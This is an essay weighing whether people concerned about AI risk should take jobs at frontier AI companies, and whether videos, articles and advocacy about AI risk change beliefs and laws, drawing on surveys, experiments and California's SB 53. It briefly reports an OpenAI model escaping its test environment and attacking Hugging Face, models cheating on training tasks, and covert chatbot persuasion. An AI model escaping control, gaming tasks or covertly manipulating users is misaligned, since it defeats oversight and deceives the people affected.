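Some critics rule the jobs out completely. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a frontier company, opens with "My answer is always 'No'" and calls helping with frontier research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells employees to "wake up and quit" in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*.

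Others took a similar line when 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full. One wrote that "there isn't at present any plan for not having AGI destroy the world", and that people should therefore publish no advances and do nothing to make AI companies look profitable. This respondent made a small exception for jobs at a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its work secret. Another's rule of thumb was "don't advance capabilities", with a small exception for research by a very careful team that publishes nothing.

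Some people inside the companies agree there is no plan. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks no company has an adequate plan, but he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that the company probably does more good than harm, since it can study the most advanced models and share evidence of danger. Carlsmith also thinks his own job could be worthwhile even if the company did harm. The critics have four main arguments against that conclusion.

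### Most jobs speed up AI

80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies bring powerful AI closer, which leaves less time to reduce the risks. Engineers do this directly, while sales staff and fundraisers bring in the money for the next training run. In its career review of these jobs, 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful".

One person's contribution may still be tiny. A respondent to the survey pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. A rough calculation shows how much that might matter. Suppose C people do capabilities work, R people do safety research, and the people in each group are equally productive. One extra capabilities worker shortens the time until powerful AI arrives by a fraction of about 1/C, and every safety researcher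 loses that fraction of their remaining time. For each year the newcomer works, the safety field therefore loses about

R / C

years of research. With 750 safety researchers and 6,000 capabilities workers, this comes to one-eighth of a year. An engineer could make up for it by spending one working day in nine on equally good safety research.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 6,000, which counts conference authors rather than the people who train frontier models. Another respondent thought that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact. In this calculation, the impact is exactly double if the safety and capabilities groups are the same size. The calculation also omits the time lawmakers lose and any rivals who speed up in response.

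It also treats time and people as interchangeable, which they may not be. The respondent who advised against advancing capabilities imagined an alignment problem that would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If humanity could survive for only five years after inventing AGI, researchers could do half the work in that time, but would need ten years beforehand to do the other half. If AGI arrived sooner, they would run out of time, even though it made their work easier.

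Some jobs at a company can speed up AI development much more than others. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds it up most, followed by better algorithms and better data. It thinks adapting a finished model to a product matters less, although a good product attracts investment. Safety work can also speed up AI, as critics say RLHF did. The essay that always answers "No" goes further, arguing that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling".

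Speeding up AI development could have some benefits. If researchers hold back while chip factories keep expanding, a later developer could suddenly use all the extra computing power, leaving less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. An unusually responsible company might also keep less careful ones from leading. 80,000 Hours takes both possibilities seriously but still thinks avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up AI is a reasonable rule. The second possibility depends on the company using its lead well, and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally makes that harder to count on.

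### What pay and colleagues do to a person's judgement

Many people who join hope to make the company more careful, but critics expect the company to change them instead. Elmore ridicules the idea that one worried newcomer will influence a company that has a thousand employees and duties to its investors. A reader of her post suspected that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

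One survey respondent described how working at a frontier AI company might change someone's view of the risk. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn machine learning, makes friends with the researchers, and comes to admire what they build. A few years later this person says the risk is overblown, though they never heard an argument for this that would have convinced them at the start. Another respondent had noticed that people at these companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and social pressure.

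Pay makes it harder to act on any remaining doubts. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers at about $550,000. 80,000 Hours has found that some people stay longer than they think they should because of "golden handcuffs", meaning high pay that rewards them for staying.

The evidence that views drift is mostly anecdotal. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Elmore, said the idea that corruption is inevitable didn't match his impression of the people he knew. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Critics would predict the opposite, but Marks gave no figures, and senior staff may have been more worried when they joined. People can also stay frightened of AI while becoming more willing to build it. Marks said that developers who believe their technology could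 cause extinction keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

There seem to be no published data on whether employees' views change the longer they stay. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) comes closest, using a survey from August 2026 to compare Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But its main findings concern AI's abilities and effects on jobs, and a single survey can't show whether working at Anthropic raises people's expectations or whether people with high expectations apply to work there. Measuring such a change would require asking new employees about the risks and asking them again each year, including those who had left.

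Carlsmith wrote down his views in 2025, before starting at Anthropic, so anyone can at least compare them with what he says in a few years. He wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He plans to keep talking to people with other views, but he wouldn't promise not to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might turn out to be right.

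### Shares and contracts

Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares, so employees may lose money if they persuade their company to delay a model. This conflict of interest matters most for people who assess whether a model is safe. One reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares when his work might show that further training was unsafe.

He replied that the conflict was real. He was accepting the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and he would reconsider as he learned more about the job. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said they hardly thought about the value of their shares when they argued for commercially costly measures. Another participant answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

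Giving the shares away only partly solves the problem. According to an employee in that discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar of shares that relatively early staff donate, for up to half of their shares. Someone with $1 million in shares could direct $2 million to charity by donating half of them. If the share price then halved, the charities would lose $1 million, so even an employee who wanted none of the money for themselves would have a reason to want the company to do well.

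A company could pay its safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares. If it stopped giving them shares without replacing the lost pay, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and Carlsmith worries that this would put off strong researchers who care about both safety and money. Staff shares may soon be worth more. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Once staff can sell their shares freely, though, it will be easier for them to give up their financial stake in the company.

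Contracts can also limit what people say, as OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements did. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there, but can otherwise write what he likes if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Someone with less of a reputation might not get such terms, and everyone has to keep genuine secrets, which could include a discovery about alignment.

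Elmore thinks that silence is the main harm and that it extends well beyond employees. In her view, some people hold back because they hope to work at a frontier company one day, and others because their friends already do. Cotton-Barratt agrees that this could happen but thinks it is a bigger problem for people who want jobs in AI policy. 80,000 Hours adds that governments and independent testing organisations may hesitate to hire a former employee who still owns shares.

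Some people join these companies so that they can warn the world if they see something terrible. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is sympathetic to this reason but argues that a new employee is unlikely to get the chance. Companies show their most sensitive information to senior staff. An employee can also usually blow the whistle only once, because the company will then keep them away from anything important. They may wait for perfect evidence and speak too late.

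### How employees lend a company credibility

Politicians and investors can't easily judge a company's safety methods, so they may look at who works there. If well-known safety researchers join, outsiders may assume the researchers have checked the company and approve of it. The company can then use their reputation to argue that it needs less regulation, even if its managers ignore the researchers' advice.

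Carlsmith accepts that his move may signal more approval than he feels. He published a long list of his disagreements with Anthropic partly to correct this, and wrote that in a wiser world nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But far more people will hear that he joined than will read his reservations. He also acknowledged the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, which could lead them to think alike and make others reluctant to criticise the company. He joined anyway because he thought the job suited him unusually well.

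Whether a company employs these people is a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic has many of them, yet the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged the company to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and to "restore credibility". The index also praised Anthropic's transparency and its tests for misalignment.

However, employees gain credibility of their own. Cotton-Barratt argued that a safety paper by Google DeepMind affected public debate much more than it would have if an unaffiliated group had published it. Employees' warnings are also harder to dismiss as ignorance. This benefit depends on employees giving warnings, so the credibility objection applies most strongly to people who join and then say nothing in public.

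### How 80,000 Hours weighs the two sides

The fullest attempt to weigh these arguments is 80,000 Hours' career review, first published in June 2023. It concludes that some of its readers could do more good at a frontier company than anywhere else, but that some of the jobs may be extremely harmful. As of September 2026, the review's last substantial update was dated August 2024, so its advice predates the AI break-ins of 2026 and Anthropic's weaker policy on pausing.

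The review draws on three expert surveys but gives figures only for the first. In that survey, roughly three of the eleven respondents firmly opposed capabilities work, two were wary by default, and six were open to it in a fairly wide range of cases. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to have a range of views, so these numbers can't show what experts in general think.

Even the more favourable respondents usually set conditions. One would support taking a junior capabilities job to learn skills if the person stayed friends with people worried about AI, but a senior one only if the person lobbied for work on the risks. Another thought capabilities work at a large company was probably good if the employee could noticeably improve trust between the leading companies, which few engineers can do.

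80,000 Hours bases its advice mainly on the type of job:

| Type of job | 80,000 Hours' view |
|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and study of possible threats | Often very valuable, though some of it also speeds up AI |
| Information security | Probably good even at a less responsible company |
| Policies for releasing models safely | Often very valuable |
| Governance research and lobbying | Often useful, but the company is helping to write its own rules |
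| Building larger or more efficient models | Avoid unless you trust the company a great deal |
| Marketing, sales, fundraising, personnel and general operations | Avoid unless you trust the company a great deal |

Some jobs fit more than one row. The staff who vetted Anthropic's training tasks made its models less likely to cheat, and probably also made them better at programming. A person's job can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other posts, and it tells employees to watch for this after they join.

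On one view, influence over a company's culture is a bonus rather than a main reason to join. Employees can act as part of a company's "conscience", but a clumsy argument for caution may make colleagues less receptive to the next one. One survey respondent suggested spending at least 95% of one's time doing the job well, because managers take criticism from a high performer more seriously. A capabilities engineer who followed this advice would spend most of their time speeding up AI development so that managers would listen to their concerns about it.

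80,000 Hours also advises people to keep enough savings to quit. It tells them to look for sacrifices that show a company's good intentions, because the staff who praise the company have mostly chosen to work there. 80,000 Hours discloses in the review that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Whether someone else would do the job anyway

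People often defend these jobs by saying that frontier companies receive many applications, so if one engineer refuses, the company will hire the runner-up, who will build the same model.

80,000 Hours doesn't find this very convincing. Hiring is imperfect, but a company that offers someone a job has some reason to think that person will do it better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the next candidate would. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talented people, in which case one more person increases the total amount of work done.

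The shortage matters because a rejected candidate may fill a job at a rival that would otherwise stay empty. Suppose Maya would do 100 units of capabilities work a year and the runner-up, Tom, would do 90. If Tom leaves the industry when Maya gets the job, her decision to join adds only 10 units. But if he goes to a rival that couldn't find anyone else, it adds the full 100, because both of them end up building frontier models. The defence works only if Tom leaves the industry or takes a job that someone else would have filled just as well.

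80,000 Hours also argues that someone who believes a job is harmful has a strong common-sense moral reason to refuse it, even if the work will go ahead without them.

Another version of the defence is that a worried engineer will be as productive as the person who would otherwise get the job, but more careful. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* objects that humanity's future might then depend on "my not being too good at my job". The objection is fair for an engineer who would make models more powerful, but much weaker for one who would check whether a test environment is really offline, since doing that job better makes the company safer.

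Elmore expects that almost nothing would change at the companies if all their safety-minded staff left. This suggests that these employees do little good there, but it also implies that they do little to speed up AI. Another reader suggested that they might help build profitable products while having no influence on safety. If so, the companies would lose something if these employees left, and would therefore have some reason to listen to them while they are still there.

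When engineers are scarce, a company struggles to replace them, so any harmful work they do matters more, but the company also has to take their objections more seriously. People therefore can't consistently excuse the harm by saying they are easy to replace while claiming influence that depends on being hard to replace.

That shortage may already be easing for some jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees' attention had become the main limit on what the agents could produce, and hiring managers increasingly wanted people with good judgement who could work on their own. A newcomer who mainly writes routine code probably speeds the company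 up less than before and has less bargaining power, while a senior engineer who directs many agents may speed it up more and be harder to replace.

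## Does communication about AI risk change beliefs and decisions?

An engineer who turns down a job at a frontier company might make videos about AI risk instead. Those videos reduce the risk only if several things happen in turn. People have to watch them, some viewers have to change their minds, some of those have to act, and a company or government then has to decide something differently. As a rough formula,

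decisions changed = people reached × share persuaded × share of those who act × decisions changed per action

If any of these numbers is close to zero, the total is too. YouTube counts views automatically, so communicators know a lot about the first number. They know much less about the second and third, and almost nothing about the last.

### What a dollar buys in attention

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects, as people already compare health charities by the years of healthy life they save per dollar. They began with YouTube, where the numbers are easiest to collect. Their unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, is a minute of watched video weighted for who watches it, how well it conveys its message and how far the rater agrees with that message:

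quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, or at a turning point in their career, counts for more. Abramovitch and Chen expected most audiences to score between 1 and 10, but suggested as much as a billion for an audience of only the American president. Qf, for fidelity, compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, the YouTuber Wentworth gave as an example of a distiller. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the rater wants people to hear the message. Someone who mainly wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video in favour of pausing AI.

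They divided the total by the cost of the videos, valuing unpaid work at the creator's market salary. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the world's average income to watch for ten minutes. Excluding production costs, it would buy about eight minutes of promotion on YouTube or 24 weighted minutes of a Super Bowl advertisement.

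### How far one score rests on judgement

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched about 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos, multiplying each video's views by its length and assuming that viewers watched a third of it on average. Miles had received roughly $300,000 in grants over three years and had been making videos for about ten, so Abramovitch estimated the total cost at $100,000 a year, or $1 million. Before any weighting, that is 31.6 minutes per dollar, only about four times what a dollar would buy in YouTube promotion.

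The rest of his score came from an audience weight of 12. Miles's own videos are the standard for fidelity, so that weight is 1, and his overall weight was also 12, which implies full marks for the message. The result is

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379

Abramovitch chose such a high weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch also pointed out that the average American earns about seven times the world average, and that Miles's viewers are unusually technical. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI risk, thought people named Miles first mainly because he was the earliest of them.

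Miles then corrected the data. He had received only about $300,000 in total, and people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. His videos for another channel, Computerphile, added roughly 97 million minutes. The table shows how the score changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Minutes (millions) | Cost (millions) | Audience weight | Weighted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
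| Original estimate | 31.6 | $1.0 | 12 | 379 |
| Same weight as the channel Rational Animations | 31.6 | $1.0 | 4 | 126 |
| Viewers count as average people | 31.6 | $1.0 | 1 | 32 |
| Actual watch time on his own channel | 46.4 | $1.0 | 12 | 557 |
| Computerphile included, grants only | 143.7 | $0.3 | 12 | 5,747 |

The estimate in the last row is too favorable because it leaves out the income Miles gave up and whatever Computerphile spent on filming. Still, people who accept the same formula can reach estimates for Miles that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even though anyone can watch his videos.

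Trazzi had a similar dispute about his own short clips. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that the clips produced 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while Trazzi calculated 389. He said that they had underestimated his viewing time about tenfold and had counted $24,000 in costs, when he had been paid $8,000 for four weeks of work. Abramovitch raised the cost estimate to $26,000, arguing that Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks and that his unpaid time should count. If Trazzi was right about the viewing time and Abramovitch about the cost, the clips produced about 120 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

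Trazzi also objected to the overall weight of 0.2 for his YouTube channel and proposed 2.7. At 0.2, a minute of his videos counted for one-sixtieth as much as a minute of Miles's, even though one of his most popular videos was an interview with Miles. But creators can be poor judges of their own work. Trazzi first gave his TikTok clips 0.9 for fidelity, then halved that score when a reader doubted that people scrolling through a feed take in very much.

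### Whether minutes are the right thing to count

The formula counts the hundredth minute someone watches the same as the first. Jeff Kaufman, a reader who discussed the estimate, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the second totals more minutes. Another reader, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and Miles got 7.

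Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video. Advertisers seem to share his doubts. Drew Spartz, whose channel AI Species scored well, said that a view of a short video earns its creator a tenth to a hundredth as much as a view of a long one. Advertisers have good reason to know which viewers buy something, but buying a product is much easier than changing career.

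A newcomer would also probably do worse than the established channels. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged that they had measured average value rather than the value of one more creator, and a reader pointed out that they had left out channels that never found an audience. Even experienced people can't predict which videos will succeed. 80,000 Hours expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its AI in Context channel's first long film, about a fictional AI takeover. The film had 8.9 million by the end of 2025.

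That film cost about $160,000 including staff time and was watched for 1.4 million hours, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. The next one, about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and got less than a third of the viewing time, at 39 cents per hour. The staff thought an hour of viewing might be worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At the lowest value, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost $33 for the first film and $117 for the second. They thought even this compared well with their other work, but admitted that they had little idea who was watching or whether the films changed what anyone did.

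80,000 Hours has nevertheless put more into films. According to its *Half-year update*, it doubled its core video staff to four in late 2025 and began a film about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It had earlier reduced its spending on digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025. So it was becoming more selective about which attention to buy.

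### What a warning does to beliefs

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest experiments on warnings about AI. They ran three online studies in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their predictions in advance. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, each with a few opening lines. Others read about present harms, such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

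Reading the extinction headlines for a minute or two had a small effect. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first study, and 0.25 points higher in the third. Both before and after reading any headlines, people worried more about present harms than about extinction, though they thought extinction would matter about as much if it happened.

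A longer text can change broader attitudes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, and asked for their views before and after. Afterwards, participants had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't.

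The result about testing is weaker than it looks because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading the articles, always in the same order. If the result is real, it is awkward for advocates, since frightening articles may make people doubt the tests that moderate campaigners want the law to require. The articles also had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, the belief that matters most to groups like MIRI.

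Hou and colleagues' main experiment, with 718 other people, compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms ("how they think") with versions that avoided such language. The wording made almost no difference. For communicators, whether to write that a model "wants" something may therefore matter more for accuracy than for persuasion, at least for a single reading.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median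 rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from broad ranges, so the median could only move in large jumps.

Most people gave the same answer twice. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
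| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people, so it means little. The other results are consistent with a talk mostly giving people arguments they haven't heard. But Soares was studying the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to attend an event called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before he spoke, their average estimate was about three times that of AI researchers surveyed in 2023. There was no control group, some attendees may have felt they ought to raise their answers, and nobody asked them again a month later.

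Other results are more discouraging. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, showed members of the American public various arguments that AI is risky. In a large round without counterarguments, the arguments increased people's worry only slightly more often than they reduced it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the poll "small and scrappy", but the results suggest that good arguments don't always persuade people.

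In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. Asking people whether an article changed their minds is a poor way to find out, because they can easily guess the answer the researcher hopes for. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in newspapers, has claimed a lasting conversion rate of 22% from its own surveys. It multiplied this rate by the newspapers' circulation to estimate that it had persuaded 1.8 million people. Its founder admitted that the readership figures might be too high. The conversion rate might also be too high, since people in a survey probably read an article more carefully than newspaper readers do.

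Together, the experiments show that warnings about AI can change what people say about it shortly afterwards. The changes are usually modest, and they are largest among people new to the topic. There is much less evidence on whether the changes last.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fake pornography. If they are right, communicators who succeed in raising concern about extinction could cause those harms to be neglected.

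Hoes and Gilardi designed their studies largely to test this. In the first, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. In the second, readers of such headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the best evidence for the critics, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the study's many comparisons. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

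So worrying more about AI's future risks doesn't seem to make people worry less about its present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, likewise found the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to present harms hadn't fallen as discussion of extinction grew.

A parliamentary committee differs from an individual because it has a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but points out that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to track how agencies and funders divided their time and money over several years, because experiments that show headlines to volunteers can't measure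 this.

### Which messages people would act on

Advocates disagree about whether to lead with extinction, and these studies give each side some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made the best experimental case for leading with something else. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them four at a time to 1,063 Americans. From each set, participants picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they may call everything important.

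Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues say this is partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives.

The test measured which message people preferred, but that may not be the message that would change what they do. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the remedy, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, and had already argued for talking about everyday harms. A message about jobs may also lead people to support a law about jobs, which would do little to stop a company from losing control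 of an AI system.

A campaign can use both kinds of message, one after the other. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One story worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present problems such as jobs, children and privacy, moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and then turned to future catastrophe. The script is promising, but focus groups are too small to measure its effect.

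Communicators could not have told the middle of that story in 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments. They had to ask people to imagine an AI system escaping human control. By the summer of 2026 they could describe one that had done something similar, so some of the older results may be too pessimistic.

### What persuasion by AI shows about persuasion

Research on AI persuasion suggests that a conversation can persuade people far more than a headline can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because it costs the person money.

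In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report a longer experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

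Neither experiment was about AI risk, so campaigners can't assume they would get the same numbers. But the contrast between 1 and 21 suggests that people change their minds much more when someone addresses the question directly and at length than when a view appears in the background. That favours García Martínez's 45-minute briefings over a slogan seen in passing. If a chatbot can hold a million such conversations at once, there is also less reason to hire many more human persuaders. But opponents of regulation can use chatbots too, and the companies that a safety law would restrict run the most popular ones.

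### Researchers as an audience

A communicator might do more good by persuading a few hundred machine-learning researchers than a million members of the public, since the researchers build the systems. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a Stanford researcher, interviewed 97 AI researchers at length about the risks of advanced AI. According to *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023), 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The interviewees were fairly evenly split on whether the basic argument for an alignment problem was valid. Those who rejected it often expected developers to solve such problems as part of their normal work.

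Gates's team contacted the researchers again about five or six months later. Of the 86 who answered, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That 15% is about 13 people, from nearly a hundred long conversations. Respondents judged the effect themselves, there was no control group, and "something new" could be as minor as reading a paper. But this is one of the few studies of communication about AI risk with data on what people did months later, and influencing even 13 people inside the field might matter a great deal.

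ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI risk a far more familiar subject, but some basic ideas still hadn't spread. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Some experts may understand the idea without knowing the name, so the figure probably understates how familiar it is.

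The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field concluded that communicators should begin by explaining the concepts clearly, which would give distillers a larger audience than the few hundred people already working on alignment. But low concern could instead cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who finds the subject silly won't read about it. Gates's results give some support to Field's interpretation, since many researchers reported changing their views after someone took them through the arguments.

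### From belief to action

Most people who accept a warning about AI do nothing about it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) found that 59% of Americans surveyed agreed with the statement, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed mostly thought other problems mattered more. But agreeing with a statement in a survey takes little effort. In 2025, Trippenbach's organisation polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they put AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Politicians can safely ignore a majority opinion if few people vote on it.

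Some communicators have got people to act by asking for one easy thing. Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) describes a video by a small YouTube channel, Siliconversations, made solely to persuade viewers to email their representatives. Sending an email takes 17 seconds with a tool built by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A film by Rational Animations, also made with ControlAI, had 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, produced far fewer emails.

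Trazzi therefore proposed replacing minutes in the formula with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. That measure would put Siliconversations, which the original list left out, near the top. Trazzi admitted that the new formula has a flaw too, because it misses long-term effects. A count of emails doesn't include a viewer who becomes a safety researcher three years later, after watching a dozen videos.

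Counting emails to legislators comes closer to measuring whether communication affects decisions, but an email is only a request, and the count doesn't show whether the legislator acted on it. A legislator's office that receives 50 copies of the same message in a day may record them as one campaign, while a single letter from a worried constituent may get a real answer.

### How California passed a safety law

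The clearest case of advocates getting a law passed is in California, where it took two attempts. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which three advocacy groups sponsored. It would have required developers of the models that cost the most to train to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut the models down, and to hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers that broke these rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

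Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him, including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist who had opposed the bill. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025 and recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to reflect these recommendations. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

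SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and respect new protections for whistleblowers. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. A company can weaken its safety policy, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

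Advocates can fairly claim much of the credit for SB 53. Encode AI and two other groups sponsored it. The defeated SB 1047 also contributed more to the law than most research papers could have, because without the fight over that bill the governor would have had no reason to commission a report when he did.

Other people and events made the second bill, SB 53, much easier to pass. The experts gave Newsom a safety policy that he could describe as his own. The leading companies had already published safety policies voluntarily, so the new law required little more of them. A broad coalition had also opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI rules, which might have made SB 53 pointless, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025.

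Public opinion probably mattered less. Polls had shown support for regulating AI both before and after the veto, so a change in Californians' views can't easily explain why the governor rejected one bill and signed the other. The two bills also differed in content and in which companies were prepared to fight them. This is more encouraging for advocates who negotiate than for communicators who hope to win by reaching millions of people.

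### The 2026 elections

By November 2026, many more politicians thought that voters cared about AI. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent issue in the congressional elections. Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and the firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

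In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, judged more cautiously that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups in favour of safety did well. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

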